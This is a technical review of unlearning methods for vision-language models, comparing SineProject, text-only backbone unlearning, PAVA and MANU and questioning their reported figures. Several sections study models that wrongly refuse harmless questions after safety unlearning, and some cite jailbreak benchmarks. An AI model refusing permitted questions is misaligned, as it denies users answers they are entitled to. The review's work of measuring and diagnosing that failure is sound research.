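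That last step doesn't follow from the bound alone. A condition number is a ratio, so a matrix with larger entries doesn't necessarily have a worse one. Multiplying A by 10 gives singular values of 30 and 10, so κ is still 3. The proof makes two assumptions that limiting the size of the weights doesn't guarantee. For the ordinary projector, it assumes that the Jacobian's smallest singular value stays bounded while the largest grows. For the sine projector, it assumes that the smallest stays away from zero.

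The weights didn't grow in the experiments. The supplement to *SineProject* reports that the overall size of W₂, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, stayed near 51.6 under both methods. The largest singular value can't exceed that number, so a condition number of 4.01 million means the smallest was at most about 0.000013. The poor conditioning therefore came from the smallest singular value being close to zero, which the theorem doesn't address.

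The limit of 1 is also very loose. W₂ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and a total size of 51.6, so a typical entry is about 51.6/4,096 = 0.013, and the sine term can change it by up to 80 times its own size. In one place the supplement gives starting values of ΔW close to 1, which would add about 0.84 to every weight and far exceed the original weights before unlearning began. Elsewhere it describes a standard random initialisation, which would be much smaller. A random start might explain part of the better conditioning, because adding random numbers to a nearly singular matrix usually raises its smallest singular value.

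In both the ordinary and the sine runs, Garg and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the projector along with rank-32 LoRA matrices in the backbone. The ordinary run trains about 25.1 million parameters, 4.2 million of them in the backbone, and the sine run trains 25.2 million. The backbone can therefore learn to refuse certain questions whatever happens to the projector.

### How much the sine projector helps

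On SafeEraser, adding the sine term to preference optimisation with prompt decoupling lowered wrongful refusals from 30.3 to 25.8 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 27.3 to 25.1 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter version. With or without the sine term, the models still refused nearly all harmful questions. The smaller model gave unsafe answers to 64.1 per cent of harmful questions before unlearning, 0.2 per cent after unlearning with the ordinary projector and 0.1 per cent after unlearning with the sine projector.

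The gain seems repeatable within this setup. Over ten random starts, wrongful refusals averaged 30.6 per cent with the ordinary projector and 25.8 per cent with the sine projector, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.1. The supplement to *SineProject* reports reductions of 4.5 to 7.6 points across six models, including InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL, which connect images to text with attention. In those models, the sine term went into the last linear layer before the backbone. But the reductions in LLaVA were only 0.8 points with gradient difference and 0.5 points with KL minimisation, each combined with prompt decoupling.

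Garg and colleagues combined the sine projector with NPO for privacy unlearning on MLLMU-Bench. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's percentage accuracy when it had to forget 5% or 10% of the people in the benchmark.

| Share forgotten | Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Starting model | 51.7 | 46.1 | 51.8 |
| | NPO | 45.6 | 42.9 | 49.5 |
| | NPO with sine projector | 43.3 | 43.2 | 51.7 |
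| 10% | Starting model | 49.2 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| | NPO | 47.4 | 44.8 | 47.9 |
| | NPO with sine projector | 41.0 | 46.2 | 56.4 |

The improvement is small at 5 per cent and larger at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, however, accuracy on celebrities ended 4.6 points above the starting model's. That gain is hard to attribute to better preservation, which suggests that the scores vary for other reasons.

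The difference was clearer after repeated deletion. After five rounds that each removed another 5 per cent of the people, accuracy on retained people had fallen from 46.8 to 41.1 per cent with NPO and from 48.1 to 44.8 per cent with the sine projector. NPO also failed to keep the first round's deletions in place. Accuracy on the people removed in that round rose from 45.6 to 56.2 per cent, compared with a rise from 43.3 to 44.5 per cent with the sine projector. If this holds up, it matters for services that receive deletion requests one at a time, where Kawakami and colleagues found severe damage. But the 56.2 per cent needs an explanation, because it is higher than the starting model's score before anything was removed.

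The method adds almost no training time or memory. On four GPUs, an epoch on SafeEraser took 42.3 minutes instead of 42.0, and peak memory rose from 18.6 to 18.7 gigabytes.

How much it reduces general visual ability is uncertain. Scores on five of the six standard tests in the supplement fell little or not at all. GQA, a test of reasoning about pictures, fell from 61.3 to 60.8, and POPE rose from 85.4 to 86.7. But MMBench fell from 64.2 to 26.4 in the smaller model and from 68.3 to 24.1 in the larger, about what guessing among four options would give. The ordinary projector did about as badly, scoring 26.0 and 23.4.

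Those MMBench figures may be wrong. Chen and colleagues summarize performance on standard tests with a score called specificity. For the smaller starting model, the six tests average 64.4, which matches its specificity score. For the sine projector, they average 58.6, but its reported specificity is 65.2. Specificity may cover other tests as well, or someone may have entered the MMBench scores incorrectly. Until that is settled, a developer can't rely on these results to show that the method preserves general visual ability.

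The data also need checking. The supplement describes SafeEraser as 14,400 examples to forget and 14,400 to retain, partly captions and dialogue, but Chen and colleagues describe three sets of 9,600 question-answer pairs. The supplement also equates forgetting 5 per cent of MLLMU-Bench with forgetting 50 celebrities, but the benchmark's forget set consists of invented people, and 5 per cent of them is 25.

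### Does poor conditioning cause the refusals?

Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between conditioning and wrongful refusals during training, and they treat poor conditioning as the cause. The sine projector improved conditioning and reduced wrongful refusals in their experiments, but they don't show that better conditioning caused the reduction, and several of their results count against that explanation.

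The ablations in the supplement to *SineProject* change the projector's weights in different ways and keep the rest of the training the same. All of them use LLaVA-1.5-7B with preference optimisation and prompt decoupling.

| Change to the projector | κ(W₁) | κ(W₂) | Wrongful refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77,600 | 1,010,000 | 30.3 |
| Limit on the largest singular value | 51,200 | 115,000 | 28.7 |
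| Weights clipped to between −1 and 1 | 69,000 | 93,200 | 34.1 |
| LoRA | 45,800 | 384,000 | 33.8 |
| Sigmoid in place of sine | 3,100 | 11,300 | 32.3 |
| Hyperbolic tangent in place of sine | 185 | 820 | 28.1 |
| Sine on W₁ only | 120 | 890,000 | 29.1 |
| Sine on W₂ only | 75,000 | 620 | 26.5 |
| Sine on both | 98 | 540 | 25.8 |

The three runs with κ(W₂) below 1,000 had the fewest refusals, which supports the claim. But clipping, LoRA and the sigmoid all improved the conditioning of both matrices and increased refusals. With the sigmoid, κ(W₂) was about 90 times lower than with ordinary training, yet the refusal rate was 2 points higher. The supplement attributes these results to the sigmoid's bias towards positive values and the abruptness of clipping. If either explanation is right, something other than conditioning has a large effect on refusals, and it could also explain the benefit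 of the sine.

Typical weights are near 0.013, so clipping them at 1 should rarely change anything. Yet refusals rose by 3.8 points with clipping, almost as much as the sine projector's whole gain.

The change over time is even harder to reconcile with the claim. In the ordinary run, conditioning worsened and refusals rose from 24.8 to 30.3 per cent, as the theory predicts. In the sine run, refusals also rose, from 16.2 to 25.8 per cent, even though conditioning improved, with κ(W₂) falling from 9,800 to 730. The correlation across both runs could still be high, because the sine run has lower condition numbers and refusal rates throughout.

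Projector depth also matters more than conditioning in these results. An ordinarily trained model with a single-layer projector and a condition number of 32,000 refused 12.8 per cent of harmless questions. The two-layer sine projector, with a condition number of 540, refused twice as many. This isn't a controlled test, because the models differ in more than conditioning, but it shows that a good condition number isn't enough to keep refusals low.

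A simpler explanation is that the model learns to refuse questions based on their wording. Without prompt decoupling, every question in the forget set appears with a harmful picture and a refusal, so the backbone can reduce its loss without using the picture. Prompt decoupling prevents this by adding the same questions with harmless pictures, and it lowered the refusal rate by about 70 percentage points. With the sine projector but no prompt decoupling, the refusal rate was still 92.1 per cent in one of the supplement's tables and 100 per cent in another.

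Tests of visual ability point the same way. After preference optimisation without prompt decoupling, the model refused every harmless question in the SARR test, but it scored 60.5 on GQA and 85.2 on POPE, within a point of the starting model. If the projector had distorted pictures badly enough to cause the refusals, these scores should have fallen as well. (The doubtful MMBench score did fall.)

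In their supplement, Garg and colleagues attribute some refusals to keywords that a question shares with harmful material. For example, the ordinary model declined to answer "Who was Harriet Tubman?" because of possible harm, while the sine model answered correctly. They also reviewed 150 questions that only the ordinary model had refused, without knowing which model had produced which response, and judged 131 of the refusals inappropriate. This confirms that the ordinary model refuses too much, but they didn't sample questions that only the sine model refused, so the figure can't show the net improvement. Of another 75 questions that both models refused, 18 were harmless. They conclude that stabilising the projector is "necessary" but "insufficient", though even "necessary" is too strong given the large effect of prompt decoupling.

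*SineProject* appeared at CVPR 2026, but no independent group seems to have published a replication. The FIUBench and PULSE comparisons showed that training the projector is not harmful in every setting.

A simple way to test whether the changed projector makes a model refuse too much would be to restore the projector from before unlearning and leave the backbone's LoRA matrices in place. If the refusals disappeared, the changed projector would be responsible for them, and if they continued, the backbone alone would be enough to produce them. Because the LoRA matrices adapted to the changed projector, it would also be worth repeating the unlearning with the projector frozen, so that its condition number couldn't change. An even simpler test for some questions is to ask them without a picture. A text-only question about Harriet Tubman bypasses the projector, so a refusal would have to come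 from the backbone.

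## What does changing only the language backbone achieve?

The backbone generates every answer, with or without a picture in the question. Training it can therefore change the model's answers to both uploaded photographs and typed names, while training the visual side can't change both. But in PULSE, training the backbone alone reduced general visual ability much more than training it together with the projector. A developer who chooses the backbone still has to decide what data to use and which backbone layers to train.

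### The bottleneck argument

In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) made an early case for changing only the backbone. They wanted models to stop giving harmful instructions. A model that refuses a harmful request in text will often comply when a picture carries part of the request, and collecting harmful pictures for training is laborious. Since the projector turns every picture into vectors in the backbone's input space, they reasoned that a backbone trained on text to withhold harmful answers should withhold them whatever form the request takes.

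They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B by training LoRA matrices in the backbone and freezing the encoder and projector. Let H be a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, H′ the same questions with a refusal as the answer, and N a set of harmless questions. The objective is

minimise −0.5 L(H; θ) + L(H′; θ) + average over N of KL(p(θ₀) ‖ p(θ))

For comparison, they trained the same backbone weights with the same loss on pictures. The harmful pictures came from FigStep, a small set of images with harmful requests printed in them. The first four rows below give the percentage of attacks whose answers the safety classifier Llama Guard judged unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces hides the harmful content in the picture and keeps the text harmless, and miniJailBreakV mixes attacks from several sources.

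| Test | Before | Unlearned on text | Unlearned on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in Pieces, LLaVA-1.5 | 75.7 | 7.5 | 28.5 |
| Jailbreak in Pieces, LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9 | 2.1 | 26.8 |
| miniJailBreakV, LLaVA-1.5 | 37.5 | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| miniJailBreakV, LLaVA-1.6 | 40.7 | 1.6 | 20.0 |
| VQA accuracy, LLaVA-1.5 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| VQA accuracy, LLaVA-1.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.2 |

Text also needed far less computation, about 2.2 hours of training compared with 14.7 for pictures.

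Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage in the picture data probably explains much of the difference between training on pictures and training on text, so the results don't show that pictures make worse training data in general. When they simply trained LLaVA-1.5 to refuse a more varied set of picture attacks, the two attack rates fell to 7.9 and 6.8 per cent, not far from the results with text.

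VQA accuracy held up after text unlearning, but VQA answers are only a word or a short phrase. On longer answers about pictures, LLaVA-1.5's score from a model that predicts human preferences fell from −0.31 to −0.48, while LLaVA-1.6's score stayed at 0.96. No run trained the encoder or the projector, so the experiment can't show whether the backbone is the best part to change.

A change to the backbone learned from text won't necessarily respond to image vectors, even though every input passes through the backbone and some change there could block any answer. Transfer to images is more likely for harmful instructions, because they resemble one another whatever prompted them. One person's address looks like anyone else's, so the model has to decide whether to withhold it based on who the question is about. In LLaVA, names and faces take effect in different layers, so a change learned from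 names may not respond to faces.

### Forgetting that fails when the picture is supplied

In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind MLLMU-Bench) found that text-only unlearning can fail when the model is shown images. They ran text-only unlearning on the language backbones of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, then put each backbone back into the full model with the original visual parts. The backbone alone did worse on the material to be forgotten, but the full model could often still answer correctly when given the images.

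*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* describes a related gap. Models trained on facts about invented people in one modality recalled them less well in the other, and the gap persisted in more capable models.

The remedy that Liu, Duan and colleagues propose prepares the backbone before any deletion request arrives. Training runs at two levels. At the inner level, a copy of the backbone with weights θ takes four ordinary unlearning steps on text, which gives new weights θ′. At the outer level, the altered copy goes back into the full model, which then answers questions with images. The outer loss is low if the model fails on the forget set and succeeds on the retain set:

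outer loss = L_forget(θ′, with images) + L_retain(θ′, with images)

θ ← θ − β × (gradient of the outer loss with respect to θ)

The gradient passes back through the four text steps, so training changes the weights from which those steps start. The goal is for a little text unlearning to work on pictures too. The method is called "stochastic" because this preparation uses random sampling, which can vary the target, the forgetting loss and the form of the questions. When a real request comes, the developer runs only the text steps.

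The tests used two collections of memes, one labelled for hatefulness and the other for harm related to Covid. The researchers grouped the memes by text similarity and chose some groups as the forget set. Averaged over both models and both collections, the new method's accuracy with images was 12.5 per cent on the forget set and 76.5 per cent on the retained memes. NPO, with its loss computed on the full model, gave 38.4 and 44.3 per cent, and gradient difference gave 18.4 and 28.6. These two baselines also changed only the backbone, but their learning rate was five times that of the new method's text steps, which may account for some of their damage.

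Low accuracy is a strange goal for this task, however. Before unlearning, a fine-tuned model correctly labelled 90.6 per cent of the hateful-meme forget set with images, and 80.8 per cent of memes it had never seen. A model trained without the forget set could probably still label many of those memes correctly. After unlearning with the new method, Qwen scored 20.8 per cent, although guessing between two labels would give about 50. The model had learned to give wrong or unusable labels for these memes. This result shows that changing the backbone can suppress answers even when the model sees the picture, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost any information.

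The main results also come from models whose preparation included image versions of the target. A fairer test of text-only deletion uses a target that the preparation didn't include. Forget accuracy usually stayed low in that test, but it rose for Qwen on Covid memes with images.

Liu, Duan and colleagues add a comparison meant to show that unlearning in the visual parts is unreliable. Its scores for three methods on hateful memes match, to two decimal places, the main results for the same methods applied to Qwen's backbone. The scores on Covid memes are nearly identical too. Unless someone explains the match, the comparison is no reason to prefer the backbone.

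### How far forgetting spreads depends on the model's design

*One Modality to Forget Them All* applies the loss from Chakraborty and colleagues to three models that connect pictures to text differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer projector. InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a network that compresses each picture into 32 vectors. IDEFICS reads the picture directly through extra attention layers placed throughout the backbone. In the results below, Balaji and colleagues trained only the backbone. The attack figures are percentages of harmful requests that the model answered without a recognised refusal phrase.

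| | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned on text, attacked with pictures | 85.6 → 0.9 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 92.6 → 0.0 |
| Unlearned on pictures, attacked in text | 73.6 → 40.3 | 95.2 → 3.1 | 100 → 31.9 |
| VQA accuracy after unlearning on pictures | 75.9 → 75.3 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 23.7 → 11.5 |

Forgetting transferred well from text to pictures in all three models, as it had for Chakraborty and colleagues. But this test used pictures from FigStep. The same text-trained models failed to refuse 58 to 69 per cent of the pictures of printed requests that Balaji and colleagues made themselves, in styles that included role play, foreign languages and encoded text.

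In the other direction, only InstructBLIP did well. Balaji and colleagues attribute this to the Q-Former, whose narrow channel ties the two kinds of input closely together. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their encoders and training histories, so the Q-Former may not be the only cause.

The study reports that training the encoder alone or the connecting layers alone gave no protection against text attacks. This was inevitable in LLaVA, where text-only questions bypass both parts. Picture attacks allow a fairer comparison, and the backbone's lead over the connecting layers on these attacks varied greatly between models. Training the connecting layers alone cut successful picture attacks by 95 per cent in IDEFICS, 36 per cent in LLaVA and 7 per cent in InstructBLIP. The connecting layers in IDEFICS are large and sit among the backbone's own layers, so the choice between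 training them and training the backbone is much less clear-cut than in LLaVA.

Balaji and colleagues also found that training less of the backbone can be better. Their method, CrossInf, estimates how strongly an update to each part of each layer would affect the model's answers in the other form, and trains only the highest-scoring 30 or 50 per cent. After unlearning on pictures, IDEFICS scored 31.7 per cent on VQA with this method and 11.5 per cent without it.

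In LLaVA, the share of text answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe fell from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent with CrossInf, but the share without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3 to 43.1 per cent. Some of those answers repeated the same sentence over and over. When asked about making a drug, for example, the model wrote that it wasn't sure it understood the question, and repeated this twelve times. A safety classifier is right to pass such an answer, but the repetition looks more like damage to the model than selective forgetting.

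### PAVA trains a quarter of the MLP layers

To remove facts about people, Ko and colleagues also update only part of the backbone, the early-to-middle MLP layers that their localisation tests had pointed to. They built PAVA (Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring) for developers who have no retain set. After a model's release, a developer may no longer have a representative sample of the training data, and collecting other people's details again would create the kind of privacy risk that the deletion is meant to reduce.

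PAVA first ranks the backbone's MLP layers by their causal-tracing effect at the image positions. It then adds rank-8 LoRA matrices to the top-ranked quarter of these layers and freezes everything else. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the top quarter is layers 7 to 13. Finally, PAVA trains the LoRA matrices with two losses.

One loss is NPO, applied to questions such as "Where does this person live?" The other, the visual-attribute anchor, uses the same portraits to protect ordinary vision. For each portrait, Ko and colleagues prepared questions that anyone could answer by looking, about hair, clothing or the background, and recorded the starting model's answers. If A is this set of portraits, questions and recorded answers, the objective is

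minimise NPO(F; θ) + λ L(A; θ)

with λ = 3. The developer needs only pictures that are already in the deletion request, and nobody has to write the answers by hand. But the anchor preserves the starting model's mistakes as well, and it says nothing directly about what the model knows of other people.

### Relevant answers and correct answers

A model can score low on the forget set because it no longer knows the facts or because it no longer answers properly. To distinguish these cases, Ko and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was relevant and whether it was correct. An answer is relevant if it is the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about where someone lives. It is correct if it shares any specific fact with the true answer. If the person lives in Munich, "Zurich" is relevant but incorrect, while an answer about marine biology is neither relevant nor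 correct.

The grading is lenient. For someone born in Wellington, New Zealand, an answer that the person may be from New Zealand counts as correct. Even a model that never learned about these people would therefore score above zero by guessing.

The table gives the results on MLLMU-Bench's picture questions when the models had to forget 5 per cent of the people. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Needs retain set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: forget relevant / forget correct / retain correct | LLaVA-1.5-7B: forget relevant / forget correct / retain correct |
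|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 100 / 84 / 83.4 | 88 / 72 / 71.1 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 98 / 54 / 87.9 | 80 / 44 / 66.5 |
| KL minimisation | Yes | 98 / 72 / 83.7 | 86 / 52 / 67.6 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 98 / 40 / 61.2 | 76 / 36 / 51.8 |
| NPO on the whole backbone | No | 100 / 60 / 73.5 | 76 / 54 / 61.2 |
| PAVA | No | 98 / 36 / 74.9 | 86 / 46 / 63.5 |

PAVA made Qwen forget the most and preserved more knowledge of the retained people than either other method that uses no retain set. MANU, which prunes neurons and uses a retain set, reached 46 per cent on the forget set but left only 45.7 per cent correct on the retain set. The forget scores are all even numbers, which would fit a set of 50 questions. If so, the four-point lead over gradient ascent is a difference of two answers, and the 13.7-point lead on retained people matters far more.

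PAVA's results are less favourable on LLaVA, where gradient difference did slightly better on both measures of correctness but gave more irrelevant answers. A developer who has a retain set would have little reason to stop using it.

Relevance showed the damage in LLaVA, falling to 76 per cent after gradient ascent and NPO. In Qwen it stayed at 98 per cent after gradient ascent, although the model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers about retained people. A model can give the right kind of answer about everyone while getting most of those answers wrong, so relevance can't replace a test on the retain set.

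High relevance with low correctness also means the model often makes something up. It may give a Zurich address for a person who lives in Munich, and the user can't tell that the address is false. Ko and colleagues count this as the ideal outcome. It stops the model from revealing the fact, but a refusal might be safer for a real person.

PAVA worked less well on larger unlearning requests and on a newer model. With 10 per cent of the people to forget, it lowered the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers about them that were correct only from 89 to 73 per cent. NPO on the whole backbone lowered that share to 68 per cent, but left 64.2 per cent of answers about retained people correct, compared with 78.4 per cent for PAVA. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with 5 per cent to forget, PAVA and gradient difference both lowered the share of correct answers about those people from 80 to 62 per cent, but gradient difference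 kept 84.2 per cent of answers about retained people correct, compared with 75.1 per cent for PAVA.

On ReMem, Ko and colleagues made LLaVA forget a single person. The share of answers about that person that contained the exact fact fell from 93 to 37 per cent, while 96 per cent of answers about the retained people were still right. Applying NPO to the whole backbone reduced the share for the forgotten person to 23 per cent, but only 70 per cent of answers about the retained people were still right.

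### What the layers and the anchor each contribute

Ko and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL's backbone with NPO, in a test that included the comparison of MLP layers by tracing rank described earlier. Only the last row includes the anchor.

| Part trained | Forget correct | Retain correct | Retain word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.0 | 83.4 | 0.681 |
| Whole backbone | 60.0 | 73.5 | 0.547 |
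| MLPs, highest-ranked | 50.0 | 76.8 | 0.650 |
| MLPs, middle-ranked | 66.0 | 72.3 | 0.554 |
| MLPs, lowest-ranked | 16.0 | 17.2 | 0.167 |
| MLPs, random | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| Attention near its tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 | 0.618 |
| MLPs, highest-ranked, with anchor | 36.0 | 74.9 | 0.644 |

Changing attention reduced correctness on the retain set about as much as changing the highest-ranked MLPs did, but removed far less from the forget set. Training only the top quarter of the backbone's MLPs was better than training the whole backbone on every measure, for both forgetting and retention.

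The collapse in the lowest-ranked and random sets is harder to interpret. After these runs, the model could hardly answer questions about anyone. Stopping earlier or using a lower learning rate might have shown more selective forgetting. Ko and colleagues also exclude layers 0 and 1 from PAVA but don't list the layers in the comparison sets. If those sets included layers 0 and 1, damage to basic processing could explain the collapse.

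The number of layers trained also matters. With the anchor, training three layers left 62 per cent of the forget answers correct, training seven or nine left 36 per cent, and training fourteen left 44 per cent.

The anchor's row is puzzling because a term that protects old behaviour should make forgetting harder. It does so among the runs with an anchor, where raising λ from 1 to 5 raised forget correctness from 34 to 44 per cent and retain correctness from 69.2 to 78.4 per cent. By that trend, forget correctness without the anchor should be 34 per cent or lower, but it was 50 per cent. Perhaps Ko and colleagues trained the two versions for different lengths of time or at different rates. The fall from 50 to 36 per cent is therefore not a clean measure of the anchor's effect.

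A comparison in LLaVA at equal levels of forgetting is more convincing. It tests whether the model can still describe what is visible in the forgotten people's own portraits, which the earlier comparisons of components did not do. With light forgetting, the anchor made little difference. With the deepest forgetting, the model with the anchor scored 7.0 points higher on new questions about visible attributes and 6.5 points higher on open-ended questions. Gradient difference did worst because its retain set contains other people's portraits, so it doesn't train the model to keep describing the forgotten people's portraits properly.

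### Removing the facts from text as well

PAVA normally trains on picture questions alone, so it doesn't guarantee full removal. To attempt full removal, Ko and colleagues tried two updates in a row on a subset of MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA. They first unlearned text questions in the MLP layers that tracing had linked to names, and then picture questions in the layers linked to faces. For the comparison model, they trained the whole backbone both times.

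After the text stage, both models' scores on fill-in-the-blank questions had fallen from 16 to 8 per cent for the people to be forgotten and from 19 to 17 per cent for the people to be retained. But only 88 per cent of the comparison model's text answers about retained people were still relevant, compared with 100 per cent for the model with the restricted update.

The picture stage widened the gap between PAVA and changing the whole backbone. Correct answers to picture questions about the forgotten people fell from 72 to 38 per cent with PAVA, but only to 64 with the whole backbone. Correct text answers about retained people started at 36 per cent and ended at 34 with PAVA and 18 with the whole backbone. The anchor again limited the loss on picture questions about retained people, where correct answers fell from 69 per cent to 59 with the anchor and 49 without it.

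This supports using separate layers for names and faces, and is close to the sequence that Wang and colleagues proposed for Visual Knowledge Distillation but didn't test. The evidence for full removal is thin, though. The starting model could fill in only 16 per cent of the blanks about these people, so the text stage had little to remove. The published results also omit text scores for the forgotten people after the picture stage, which would show whether the first deletion survived the second.

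### Recovery after retraining, and what remains untested

Ko and colleagues then checked how easily the facts came back in Qwen2.5-VL. In each attack, they retrained the unlearned models on 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the forgotten people and measured the correctness of answers about the rest. Averaged over the three attacks, correctness rose by 2.3 points with PAVA, 4.3 with KL minimisation, 4.7 with gradient difference, 8.7 with NPO and 19.7 with gradient ascent.

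PAVA's lead is larger when recovery is measured against what each method had removed. KL minimisation had removed only 12 points, so its 4.3-point rise recovered more than a third of them, while PAVA had removed 48. However, the sample is small: if the test has two questions for each person, PAVA's rise of 2.9 points in the strongest attack is about one more correct answer. Ko and colleagues also say that the test doesn't certify removal and that stronger extraction attempts remain to be tried.

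Every result comes from one run with one random seed, on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. As in the localisation tests, the people used to test PAVA are curated profiles, and the developer has to select the layers again for each new model.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns general visual ability. Word overlap on questions about real celebrities fell only slightly in Qwen, from 0.418 to 0.408, and the anchor preserved descriptions of the forgotten portraits. But Ko and colleagues don't report a standard test such as MMBench, on which backbone-only training lowered scores in PULSE. Running MMBench on models trained with PAVA and with NPO applied to the whole backbone, at the same level of forgetting, would show whether training fewer layers avoids that loss.

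## Can neurons and layers be chosen by the modality they serve?

PAVA selects whole MLP layers and MMUnlearner masks single weights, while several other methods select neurons. A neuron in an MLP block is one of the block's intermediate values, together with the weights that compute it and the weights that pass it on. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 350,000 neurons in the backbone and 100,000 in the encoder. If some neurons respond mainly to a person's face and others to the person's name, a developer might be able to remove both groups without changing the rest of the model.

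### How MANU scores a neuron

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MANU, a method built on this idea. The same group had created MLLMU-Bench, where they noticed that after unlearning from picture questions, a model could often still give the facts in response to text questions. They suspected that picture and text questions activate different neurons.

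MANU involves no training. It runs the starting model on the forget set and the retain set, each in a version with pictures and a version in text alone, and records how strongly every MLP neuron in the encoder and the backbone responds. For one of these sets, let p and t be a neuron's average absolute activation on picture questions and on text questions. Let Nₚ and Nₜ be the numbers of picture and text questions on which the activation exceeds a threshold, and let P and T be the sums of the squared activations. Three of MANU's four scores are

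magnitude = |p − t| / (p + t)

frequency = |Nₚ − Nₜ| / (Nₚ + Nₜ)

strength = √(|P − T| / (P + T))

The fourth, which we can call spread, increases with the variance of the activations on each kind of question. MANU adds the four scores to get the neuron's importance I, once for the forget set F and once for the retain set R, and then divides:

neuron's score = I(F) / I(R)

A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Finally, MANU ranks all the neurons and sets the weights of the top few per cent to zero.

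### Four neurons as an example

Suppose a model has four neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and there are as many picture questions as text questions. For simplicity, suppose each neuron responds equally to every question of the same kind, so the spread is zero.

| Neuron | Forget set, picture / text | Retain set, picture / text | I(F) | I(R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pictures of the people to be forgotten | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 2.70 |
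| B: the people to be forgotten, in either form | 3.0 / 3.0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |
| C: pictures of anyone | 3.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| D: mainly the retained people | 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 2.70 |

On the forget set, neuron A has a magnitude score of 2/4 = 0.5 and a strength score of √(8/10) = 0.89. Its frequency score is 0 because the neuron exceeds the threshold on every question of both kinds. If MANU pruned half of the neurons, it would remove A and D.

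A developer would want to remove A and keep C. But D hardly responds to the people to be forgotten, and removing it would damage answers about everyone else. B gets the lowest possible score even though it responds strongly to those people and to nobody else.

This happens because the first three scores measure how unevenly a neuron responds to pictures and text, not how strongly it responds to the forget set. A neuron that holds a fact used in both kinds of question would therefore look unimportant. Only the fourth score, the spread, could correct this. B's score would rise if its response varied between forgotten people, and D's would fall if its response varied between retained people. The spread is also the only score without an upper limit, so its weight in the total depends on the scale of the activations.

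Text-only questions never pass through the encoder, so t, Nₜ and T are all zero for its neurons. The first three scores therefore equal 1 for any encoder neuron that responds to pictures at all, on both the forget set and the retain set. Unless the text questions come with a placeholder image, only the spread can distinguish one active encoder neuron from another.

### What pruning removed

On MLLMU-Bench, with 5 per cent of the people in the forget set, MANU lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on that set from 51.7 to 41.3 per cent, averaged over picture and text questions. Accuracy on the retained people fell from 46.1 to 43.4 per cent. Idefics2-8B's accuracy fell more, from 53.8 to 37.1 per cent on the forget set and from 46.1 to 42.7 per cent on the retained people. Liu and colleagues report that MANU lowered accuracy about equally on both kinds of question, whereas gradient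 ascent and gradient difference affected picture questions more.

They also varied the share of neurons that MANU pruned. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy with 10 per cent of the people to forget.

| Neurons pruned | Forget set | Retain set | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| 2% | 38.4 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| 5% | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 34.2 | 43.1 |

Pruning the top-ranked 2 per cent of neurons lowered the score by 10.8 points on the forget set and 1.8 on the retain set. Raising the share from 2 to 10 per cent lowered it by another 3.6 points on the forget set and 10.7 on the retain set. Despite the weaknesses in the formula, the top of the ranking therefore picks out neurons that matter more for the forgotten people, but the neurons just below it matter more for everyone else. A developer who prunes slightly too much gains little extra forgetting and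 does much more damage to what the model should retain.

Liu and colleagues tested general ability with MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and LLaVA-Bench, which rates open-ended answers. After pruning, LLaVA did about as well on both as a model that had only been told not to reveal personal information. This is better evidence on general ability than most unlearning papers offer, but MMMU depends heavily on subject knowledge and could miss some damage to basic perception.

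### Later tests of MANU disagree

Two other groups have used MANU as a baseline for their own methods. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares it with MIP-Editor. Ko and colleagues compared it with PAVA, and in *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) the same five researchers compared it with a method that trains only the vision encoder. All the results below are percentages before and after removing 5 per cent of the people. The original test averages picture and text questions, while the other groups' MLLMU-Bench results are for picture questions.

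| Test | Model and benchmark | Measure | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (original) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | multiple choice | 51.7 → 41.3 | 46.1 → 43.4 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | multiple choice | 56.8 → 56.0 | 51.6 → 52.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | multiple choice | 39.2 → 40.8 | 39.0 → 43.8 |
| Ko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | correct free answers | 72.0 → 50.0 | 71.1 → 62.9 |
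| Lee and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReMem | exact match | 93.3 → 20.0 | 100 → 96.9 |
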